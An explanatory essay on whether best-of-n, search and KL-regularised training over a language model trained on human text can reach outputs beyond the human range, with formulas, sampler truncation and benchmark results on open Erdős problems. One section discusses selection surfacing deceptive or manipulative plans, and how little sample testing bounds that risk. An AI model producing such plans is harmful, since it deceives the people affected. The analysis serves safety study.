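# Does a prior learned from human data bound what selection over its samples can reach?

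## The argument that selection cannot leave the human range

A large language model is a program that estimates how a text will continue. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and it can then write its own essays, software and mathematical proofs. Users with a hard problem often have the model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times and keep the best attempt. A common view is that this attempt can be no better than what some person would have written, because everything the model learned came from people.

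### Tokens, priors and samples

The model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a comma. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these add up to one. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets most of the probability, and words like "a" or "located" get a little. The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make an output with probability 0.01.

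Training sets these numbers by running the model over real text and adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's answers.

The *prior* is the model's probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt, before any selection. The *human distribution* is the distribution of outputs that people would write in the same situation. The prior is an estimate of the human distribution, shifted somewhat by later training, and it can give an output too much or too little probability.

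Sampling generates text from the prior by picking the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, appending it, and repeating with new probabilities until the output ends. Sampling twice from the same prompt usually gives two different outputs. Selection means drawing samples and keeping those that a *scorer* rates highly. The scorer can be a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests, a person, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's ratings.

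The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which draws n independent samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Search scores unfinished outputs and draws further samples that continue the promising ones. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

All of these move the final output away from the prior, and the usual measure of how far is the KL divergence, after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. To compute it for two distributions, take each output's probability under the first, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its first probability to its second, and add up the results. The answer comes in units called nats. Suppose a prior gives a worse answer 0.9 and a better answer 0.1, and after selection the two come up equally often. The divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1)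 is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Best-of-7 does roughly this, since seven draws include the better answer 52% of the time. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and that of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.37 nats. It is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under the second.

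### Three premises

With these terms, the argument that selection cannot leave the human range takes three lines.

1. Selection never returns an output to which the prior gives zero probability.
2. A prior learned from human data gives probability only to what humans would produce.
3. So selection returns only what humans would produce.

The first line is close to a truism for best-of-n, because a scorer can only rank the outputs the sampler produces, and the sampler never produces an output of probability zero. The second line is a claim about trained models, and it could be false. People tend to accept it without noticing, because "the model learned from human text" sounds as though it settles which outputs the model can give.

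A toy prior illustrates the first line. Suppose a prompt asks for a program to do some calculation, and the model can give four answers, each faster than the one before. The scorer times the samples and keeps the fastest. The table shows the result for a thousand samples.

| Answer | Probability under the prior | Chance that 1,000 samples include it | Chance that best-of-1,000 returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
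| First (slowest) | 0.90 | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| Second | 0.099 | practically 100% | 37% |
| Third | 0.001 | 63% | 63% |
| Fourth (fastest) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

One draw misses the third answer with probability 0.999. A thousand draws all miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, which leaves the 63% chance of finding it at least once. No number of samples will produce the fourth answer, although it would score higher than all the others.

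Few people who rely on the argument need the probability to be literally zero. In the weaker version, a prior learned from human data gives only negligible probability to outputs humans would not produce, and selection practically never returns outputs with negligible probability, so in practice it returns what humans would produce. This version is easier to believe but less precise, because what counts as negligible depends on how many samples someone draws. Ten samples include the third answer about 1% of the time, which most people would call negligible, but five thousand samples include it more than 99% of the time. The weaker argument can therefore hold only for a model together with a given number of samples.

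It also matters whether a person would have written the third answer. If a clever programmer would come up with it once in a thousand tries, then best-of-1,000 has found a rare but human answer, as the argument predicts. If no programmer would have written it, the second premise fails in both versions for that prompt and that number of samples. The probabilities alone cannot show which case holds, so the prior has to be compared with what people would actually write.

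### Who holds that human data sets a limit

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the most prominent recent statement of this argument. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that imitation alone can go beyond human ability on many important subjects. They give several reasons, only some of which concern the prior.

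One concerns the supply of human data. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, the knowledge that models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit", because developers have used up most of the high-quality sources or soon will. That is a forecast about how fast models will improve with more human text, not about what selection can find in an existing model.

They come closer to the second premise when they claim that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot capture them. The training text does not contain the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. But the second premise requires the trained model to give that proof zero or almost zero probability, and the proof's absence from the text does not by itself establish this.

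Silver and Sutton argue that the scorer can also impose a ceiling, which they call "impenetrable". If an expert rates a system's proposals before anyone has tried them, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. In the toy example, a judge who finds the third answer ugly would reject it every time it was sampled, so the selected answer would stay ordinary even though the prior gave the third answer enough probability. They propose scoring by real-world results instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials.

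They also worry that a model inherits habits of thought from its data. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. A system that doesn't test its ideas this way becomes, they say, "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

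None of this adds up to the three-premise argument in full generality, and one of their own examples cuts against the broad reading. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, started from about a hundred thousand proofs that people had written. Reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more through interaction with a proof-checking system, and AlphaProof went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So Silver and Sutton think a system that begins with human data can get past it, provided that it has a sound scorer and learns from the results. (How much of that comes from the learning, and how much was already in the starting model, is itself in dispute.)

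On his own, Sutton is more sceptical of language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel suggests to him that imitation supplies a good prior, a stock of reasonable approaches that gets some answers right and from which further training can start. Sutton disagrees. He says that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that there is no such truth in a language model's training because nothing defines the right thing to say.

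Part of this disagreement is over the word "prior". Here a prior is only a distribution over outputs, and the scorer supplies the standard of right and wrong afterwards. Sutton seems to allow for something like that in mathematics, where he accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He is firmer about the physical world, where he thinks a system has to learn consequences by acting. His objection is that most practical settings lack a good scorer, or any learning from one, and it has less force against selection where a checker exists.

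Both men have since built companies around this view. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, from January 2026, describes him as seeing language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion in September. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* puts it. The investment shows that people take the position seriously, but it is little evidence for or against the second premise.

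### Who denies it

The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect a lot of progress from language models. The best-known direct reply is an older post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In the comments he spells out the reasoning he is attacking, which is that we only train AIs to imitate human text, "so that process can't make them get any smarter than the text they're imitating". He argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it, so training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

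Yudkowsky argues against a similar argument, though, and refuting it does not quite refute the three-premise one. He is concerned with what the model is able to do, while the three premises concern which outputs it gives probability to. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes he will make and perform them on stage. She is less error-prone than he is, but her performance is still full of his errors. A model like that could have abilities beyond any of its sources while its prior gave almost all its probability to ordinary human answers, mistakes included. Whether selection could then find the better answers would depend on how much probability was left for them.

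Another objection in the same comments challenges the second premise from the opposite side. One commenter, summarising an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that a model in use processes its own earlier output as if a person had written it, so each sampled token can carry the text further from anything in the training data. In the commenter's chess example, a model says a queen has been captured when it is still on the board, then bases its analysis on that mistake. If that is right, samples routinely leave the human range by becoming nonsense. This would refute the second premise as worded, but it would not show that selection can lead to discoveries, since a scorer would discard most such text.

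### What people hope to get from the argument

Such a limit would be good news for people worried about AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that even an implausibly capable text predictor might pose no danger. In his view, text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the sources the model learned to predict would have produced it. He claims only that it is "not obvious" there would be a problem. Others extend this argument to selection, reasoning that if every sample is something a person might have written, then so is the best of a thousand. A developer could then search a model hard for effective plans and still expect plans of a familiar kind.

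Even if all three lines of the argument are true, they are not enough to justify the hope. What humans would produce includes fraud, sabotage and propaganda, so an output can be well inside the human range and still be far from ordinary human behaviour. Selection moves outputs towards the edges of that range whenever the scorer rewards what is there. In the toy example, best-of-1,000 most often returns an answer that the model would give only once in a thousand samples without selection. The distribution of selected answers is about 4.6 nats from the prior, compared with 0.51 in the two-answer example. If the third answer were a plan that worked by deceiving someone, the fact that a person could have thought of it would not reduce the harm to the victim.

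Under the weaker version, whether the hope holds also depends on how many samples someone draws. A developer who sees nothing strange in ten samples learns very little about what a thousand contain, and someone else may draw a million.

Silver and Sutton want systems to leave the human range, though they acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

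## Support: what selection can never do

The argument's first premise was that selection never returns an output outside the prior's *support*, the set of outputs to which the prior gives a probability above zero. This can be proved for selection over a fixed prior, and the proof also gives an exact formula for how selection changes the probabilities within the support.

### Why zeros stay at zero

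Best-of-n keeps zeros at zero because it returns only outputs that it has drawn.

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the prior one at a time, accepts each with a probability that is higher for better scores, and stops at the first one it accepts. The chance that it returns a given output is proportional to the output's prior probability times its acceptance probability. If the prior probability is zero, the output is never returned, however good its score would have been.

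KL-regularised optimisation looks for a whole new distribution that earns a high reward on average (the reward is the scorer's number for an output) without moving far from the prior. Call the prior p and the new distribution q. The best q is the one that maximises

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

where KL(q, p) is the divergence of q from p, and β is a positive number that sets how hard the selection pushes. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, this objective appears both in training on human preferences and in training on checkable answers, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

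If q gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under p, the divergence is infinite, and so is the penalty. Such a q is never the best one, because setting q equal to p incurs no penalty and still has the prior's average reward. The argument depends on the penalty, since without it the best q would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward, even if that output had zero probability under p.

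### The reweighting formula

The objective has an exact solution:

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is an output, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Many papers put the constant on the penalty instead and divide the reward by β, so a large β in one paper can correspond to a small β in another.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln q* = ln p + βr − ln Z. Put this into the definition of the divergence, for any distribution q at all, and the result is

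KL(q, q*) = KL(q, p) − β × (average reward under q) + ln Z.

Rearranging,

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p) = (ln Z − KL(q, q*)) / β.

The left side is the objective, and only KL(q, q*) on the right side depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest only when q is q*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at one.

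*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that research on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered" it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, in which p is the belief before any evidence and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief by the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence. The same is true of the formula, because the exponential of a finite reward is finite.

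Rejection sampling can carry out this update exactly. If no reward is above zero, exp(β × r) lies between 0 and 1, and if a sampler accepts each output with that probability, the accepted outputs follow q*.

### What a right-or-wrong reward changes

In mathematics and programming the scorer often gives only 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, work out the formula for this case. Let c be the total probability that the prior gives to correct outputs. Every correct output then gets multiplied by the same factor,

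exp(β) / (1 − c + c × exp(β)),

and nothing in the factor depends on which correct output it is. Suppose a problem has a usual correct solution, an unusual one, and a third that is also correct but has prior probability zero. With β = ln 9, or about 2.2, the factor is 5.

| Output | Reward | Prior | After reweighting, β = ln 9 | Limit as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers together | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
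| Usual correct solution | 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unusual correct solution | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correct solution outside the support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual solution is four times as likely as the unusual one in every column. The middle distribution is 0.51 nats from the prior, and Wu and colleagues prove that no distribution that gives a correct answer at least half the time is closer to the prior. Stronger selection raises the factor towards 1/c, here 10, and the divergence towards ln(1/c), here 2.3 nats. Neither can exceed its limit, because at that point no wrong answers remain.

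Best-of-n has the same property if it breaks ties at random. It makes a correct answer more likely, but which correct answer it tends to select depends on the prior. A developer who wants an unusual solution needs a scorer that rates it higher, such as for its speed or brevity. The odds then shift by a factor of exp(β × d), where d is the difference in reward. So a pure correctness check finds correct solutions in roughly the style the model already tends to produce, which for a model trained on human text is presumably fairly human.

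All of this assumes an ideal optimiser and a fixed prior. Training that changes the model's weights only approximates the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out for the popular algorithms. Such training can lose correct solutions that the formula would keep.

### A language model has almost no zeros

How much the first premise excludes depends on how many outputs have probability zero. A language model with an unrestricted sampler has no such outputs.

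The model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If three tokens have scores of 10, 8 and −20, their probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00000000000008. The third is tiny but still above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. Hence, as Wu and colleagues state, a softmax with finite scores gives positive probability to every finite output that the generation rules permit.

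The model gives some probability to every proof short enough for it to write out, including proofs no one has found, and to every page of gibberish. This support doesn't come from learning, since a network with random weights and a softmax output has the same support.

Softmax is the standard choice, but some alternatives can give tokens zero probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes one, sparsemax, which assigns exactly zero to low-scoring tokens.

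Full support is of little use by itself. Suppose a typist strikes 27 keys at random, the 26 letters and the space bar. Every string of letters and spaces has positive probability, including "methinks it is like a weasel", a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. The chance of typing it in one attempt is 1 in 27^28, or about 1 in 10^40. A billion typists who each made a billion attempts a second would need, on average, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. A scorer that recognised the line instantly would not help, because the line would almost certainly not appear in any feasible number of attempts. The language model also has full support, but it differs from the typist in how much probability it gives to good outputs, which determines how many samples a search needs.

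### Where real zeros come from

Most systems modify the softmax distribution before sampling from it. Unlikely tokens are usually poor choices, and a long text gives a sampler thousands of chances to pick one. Developers therefore often truncate the distribution at each step by setting the probabilities of some tokens to zero and rescaling the others. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common truncation rules. The last column of the table shows the results of applying them to four tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03.

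| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Survivors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | the k most probable | 0.60, 0.30 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | the smallest set of most probable tokens that together reach p | 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 |
| Min-p, 0.2 | those with at least this fraction of the top token's probability | 0.60, 0.30 |
| Epsilon, 0.02 | those above a fixed probability | all four |

These zeros are exact. The code of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, sets the score of each token outside the top-k or top-p set to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

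Truncation cuts ordinary language as well as nonsense. According to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". Top-p sampling at 0.95 then keeps only "is", so "My name was" and "My name's" can never appear, though people often write both.

The cuts also add up over a long output, because a single forbidden token rules out the whole text. If the rule removes just 1% of the probability at each step, more than 99.99% of the 1,000-token texts that the full model would write contain at least one forbidden token. Lowering the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, makes the cuts deeper. A value below 1 makes likely tokens likelier still, though it creates no zeros itself. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, top-p at 0.95 keeps the first two at temperature 1 but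 only the first at temperature 0.6, because its probability rises to 98%. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p at 0.95 in their tests.

A truncated sampler rules out nearly all exact strings but probably a much smaller share of solutions, since a proof has many wordings and only one has to survive. With truncation on throughout, the base model that Wu and colleagues tested solved none of a set of dice puzzles with four attempts at each and all of them with 8,192. When a model never succeeds, sampling alone can't show whether truncation is the cause. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show only that the chance of success on each attempt is probably below about 1 in 2,700, not that it is zero. Raising p to 1 removes the truncation but also produces more nonsense in the samples.

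A mask deliberately sets the probability of some tokens to zero. If a program needs output in a fixed data format, the sampler can forbid any token that would break the format's grammar. vLLM can also restrict sampling to a list of allowed tokens or exclude particular words. If a model can output only the letters A to D, no number of samples will produce an essay.

A length limit rules out any solution longer than the limit. Wu and colleagues stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens. One small model in their tests averaged about 16,400 tokens on questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, so the limit may well have cut some answers short.

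### Zeros from rounding

The last source is the limited precision of the 32-bit format in which computers usually store these numbers. This affects a common method for drawing a token, which adds random Gumbel noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With ideal noise, the method draws each token with exactly its softmax probability. But an unlikely token wins only when its noise is very large, and the computer's noise has a maximum, so a token with a low enough score can never be drawn.

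In JAX, a library for numerical computing, that maximum is about 16 in the default 32-bit mode. Its documentation warns that draws from a list of probabilities are biased for events less likely than about 1 in 10 million, which matches the maximum because exp(−16) is about 10^−7. A more precise mode raises the maximum to about 32, lowers the probability threshold to about 10^−14, and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

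Sampling goes from biased to practically impossible for tokens a little further behind the leader. The leading token's noise almost never falls below −4, so a token that trails it by 20 points, which should come up about once in 500 million draws, practically never does. If a token trails by more than about 100 points, its probability rounds to zero in 32 bits. The CPU version of vLLM also limits the noise by seeding it at each step with one of 2^31 values, so each step has at most about two billion possible noise patterns.

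Rounding matters much less than truncation because it acts on each token's probability, not on the probability of the whole output. A 1,000-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10^−301, yet a sampler can easily produce answers like it. Rounding removes only outputs with at least one token that is extremely improbable in its context, and selection would have needed many millions of samples to find most of those even without rounding.

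So the first premise is true, but strict support excludes very little. The zero probabilities that matter in practice come from settings, which a developer can change without retraining the model, and they rule out everyday phrases as readily as strange ones. The second premise, read literally, is false for any model that ends in a softmax, because the model gives some probability to outputs that no person would ever produce. These points don't refute the weaker version of the premise, that this probability is negligible.

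## Mass: how rare an output can be and still be found

A language model gives some probability to almost every output, so whether selection can find a solution depends on how many samples that would take. With a right-or-wrong scorer, that number depends on the *mass* of the correct outputs, s, which is the sum of their probabilities under the prior. This is the chance that a single sample passes, and it varies with the model, prompt, sampler settings and scorer. A better prompt can raise s a great deal, and a harsh truncation rule can reduce it to zero.

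### How many samples a search needs

By the same reasoning as in the toy example, n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

When s is small, the chance that all n samples fail, (1 − s)^n, is very close to exp(−ns), so only the product ns matters. At ns = 1 the chance of at least one success is 63%. It reaches 95% when ns equals ln 20, or about 3, so a search needs roughly 3/s samples to be 95% sure of a success. The last column of the table assumes a price of one cent per sample.

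| Mass of correct outputs | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Cost of the 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | $0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | $30 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million | 3 billion | $30 million |

A search's chance of success rises from 5% to 95% when the number of samples grows about 58-fold. So for a fixed number of samples, there is a fairly sharp line between outputs the search is likely to find and outputs it has a negligible chance of finding.

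The formula also sets an upper limit on s when every sample fails. After n failures, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which gives the earlier figure of 1 in 2,700 for 8,192 failures. Showing by sampling that s is below one in a million would take about three million samples, all of them failures.

### How far selection can raise a probability

Best-of-n can return an output from a given set only if at least one of its n samples falls in that set. If the set has mass p, the probability of this is at most the sum of the n samples' separate probabilities, n × p. Best-of-n therefore returns a member of the set with probability at most n × p, whichever scorer is used. In the earlier example of four programs, 1,000 samples raised the probability of the third from 0.001 to 0.63, a 632-fold increase.

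*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output when no two outputs have the same score. That probability is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one sample scores no higher than the output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The output's prior probability is F − G, and F^n − G^n is at most n times as large. For the third program, F is 1 and G is 0.999, which gives 0.63 again.

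This limit is somewhat reassuring for people who worry that selection will find harmful outputs. If harmful plans have a mass of one in a billion, best-of-1,000 returns one with probability at most one in a million, even if the scorer ranks harmful plans above everything else. But a developer rarely knows the mass. A developer who reads m samples and sees no harmful plan can conclude with 95% confidence that the mass is below about 3/m, so best-of-n could still return a harmful plan with probability up to 3n/m. Testing with only n samples therefore guarantees nothing, and bringing the limit down to 1% takes 300n samples.

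There is also a limit on how far the whole distribution can move. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the prior is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This result can be derived by replacing each output with its rank u, the fraction of the prior's probability that lies on lower-scoring outputs. If individual outputs are very improbable, the rank of one random sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n such ranks has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u for the highest rank is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

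For n = 10,000 the limit is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), and each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats. Several earlier papers treated this limit as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show with a coin toss that it can be much too high. If a prior gives heads and tails equal probability and the scorer prefers heads, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the limit keeps growing with n. The limit is close to exact for long texts, where n samples practically never repeat, provided that the scorer gives few ties. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends it to scorers that give ties.

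Mroueh also derives a limit on the score from the divergence D between the selected distribution and the prior. If the scores of ordinary samples have a standard deviation of σ and tails that thin out at least as fast as a bell curve's, selection can raise the average score by at most σ × √(2D). That limit is about 4 standard deviations for best-of-10,000 and about 5 for best-of-1,000,000. Selection can gain more if high scores are more common than a bell curve implies, but that depends on the prior and a better selection method would not change it.

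### One string and a whole class

Twelve bits look very small next to the improbability of a long text. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and the model's average surprise is 0.5 nats per token, which means a typical token has a probability of about 0.6. The probability of that exact text is then exp(−500), or about 10^−217, so no search will ever draw it.

But a search does not need that exact text. Suppose that at just over 700 of the 1,000 tokens, the proof could continue in two equally good ways, such as "so" or "hence", or *x* or *y* as a variable name. That makes about 10^214 versions of the proof, with a total mass of about 10^−3. Three thousand samples would very probably include at least one of them.

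Real models show the same gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, averaged about 16,400 tokens per answer on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Wu and colleagues measured an average uncertainty of 0.45 nats per token in those answers, so the full text of a typical answer had a probability of very roughly 10^−3,200. Yet 31% of the answers were correct. Over 32 attempts at a question, the final answers were about as spread out as eight or nine equally likely options, so nearly all the variety was in the reasoning that led to them.

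So the fact that nobody would have written a particular text is very weak evidence about whether selection could find an equivalent one, since the model would almost never write that exact text again either.

Rewording can add only so much mass, though. Suppose every proof of some theorem has to use one construction, and the model tries it once in 100,000 attempts. Then the mass of all correct proofs is at most 10^−5, however many ways there are to write up the rest. If a proof needs two such ideas, and the second is just as rare once the model has the first, the mass is at most 10^−10. Problems are hard for selection mainly because of rare required steps like these, and much less because of the length of the solution.

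### What repeated sampling has found

Wu and colleagues measured how the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct, grows with k on the dice puzzles mentioned earlier, whose answers are fractions. The right-hand column shows the formula's prediction if every puzzle has the same mass of correct answers, with that mass chosen to match the result at 1,024 samples.

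| Samples per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Prediction with one shared mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 20% | 4% |
| 256 | 36% | 15% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 48% |
| 2,048 | 54% | 73% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 93% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 99.5% |

Someone who tried the model once on each puzzle would have concluded that it couldn't solve them. The model clearly doesn't put the same probability mass on a correct solution to every puzzle, since a fifth of the puzzles were solved within 64 samples and half were still unsolved after 1,024. Reinforcement learning later cut the number of samples needed to solve all the puzzles to 32.

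The end of the curve rises more steeply than expected. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 samples solved only about one in nine of the remaining puzzles. If samples are independent, the puzzles still unsolved at that point tend to be harder, so the next 2,048 samples should have solved about a fifth of them, but they solved 70%. This may be due to chance in a small set of puzzles or to some difference between the runs. The checker also looked only at the final fraction, so a lucky guess counted as a success. The curve is good evidence that sampling can find outputs with masses well below one in a thousand, but its exact shape is less reliable.

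On boxnet, another task from the same study, the success rate rose more slowly and evenly. The model solved 2.4% of the questions with one sample and 34.5% with 16,384, and each of the 14 doublings added between 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points. Such a curve appears when masses are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many questions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples then lets the model solve a similar share of new questions. The chance of success on any single question still follows the steep formula, and the climb is slow only because the curve averages over questions of very different difficulty. If this pace continued, solving every question would take several trillion samples per question.

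Even a few repeats can matter on hard problems. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved six of 48 research-level mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### Masses too small to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a mass too small for direct counting. It draws from an altered distribution that produces the rare output more often, then weights each successful sample by its probability under the original prior divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose a hint in the prompt makes a trick appear in one sample out of ten, and each such sample is 100,000 times more likely with the hint than without it. Then 100 samples contain about ten successes, each with a weight of 10^−5, and the estimated mass is 10 × 10^−5 / 100, or one in a million. Direct sampling would need millions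 of draws to measure that. The method gets unreliable for long texts, because small differences in each token's probability multiply until one or two samples carry almost all the weight.

Another way to measure s is to split the task at a milestone. If every proof must first state a certain lemma, s is the chance of reaching the lemma times the chance of finishing from there. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, several thousand samples are enough to measure each, even though s is one in a million. A search can use the same split by restarting from the lemma, which is the idea behind staged selection.

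A cruder check works even when the model never succeeds. Wu and colleagues took worked solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how much probability the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave them. On a set of olympiad problems, Claude's solutions averaged about 0.41 nats of surprise per token where the small model had solved the problem itself, and about 1.79 where neither it nor its retrained version ever had. The gap was narrower for DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 0.16 against 0.48, perhaps because the small model had learned from that model's writing. These figures hint at which problems have rare solutions under the small model, but they don't estimate the total probability of a correct answer, because they measure only one way of writing each solution. Even at 0.41 nats per token, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10^−179.

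### Open problems on a fixed budget

Puzzles and exam questions have known answers, so they can't show directly whether selection finds things nobody has written. Open problems in mathematics are a more direct test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

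Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

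The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two conjectures counted as solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved. The data do not show that repeating the $300 attempt would have solved the three extra conjectures, because every recorded solution to them cost more than $300. The benchmark run also solved conjecture 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. That attempt went over $300, to $405, because Epoch had metered the unreleased model at too low a price.

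These attempts also differ from the formula's samples. In each one, the model worked as an agent that wrote Lean code, ran the checker, read the errors, revised its proof and handed parts of the work to copies of itself. A single attempt therefore includes a long chain of dependent steps, with a good deal of selection along the way. The formula still applies to whole attempts if s is the chance that one attempt succeeds, but only when all the attempts use the same set-up, and these did not.

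The failures don't rule out much either. If three attempts at a conjecture all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is still 63%. Conjectures 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts. Across all 172 failures, the average chance is probably no more than a few per cent, but a hundred attempts could still solve some of these conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom judge, after what they call a superficial look, that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs of conjecture 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 are essentially the same. So the model had more than one way to settle the conjectures it solved every time, which is consistent with mass adding up over a class.

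Different models have different priors, and the list has since shrunk fast. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The commentator thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the unreleased model behind the release tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, or about one family for every eleven problems.

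Such denominators are rare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (January 2026) cites a database that put the success rate of AI attempts on Erdős problems at one to two per cent, mostly on the easier ones. It also reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people rarely publish the failures. We can't calculate s from the successes alone.

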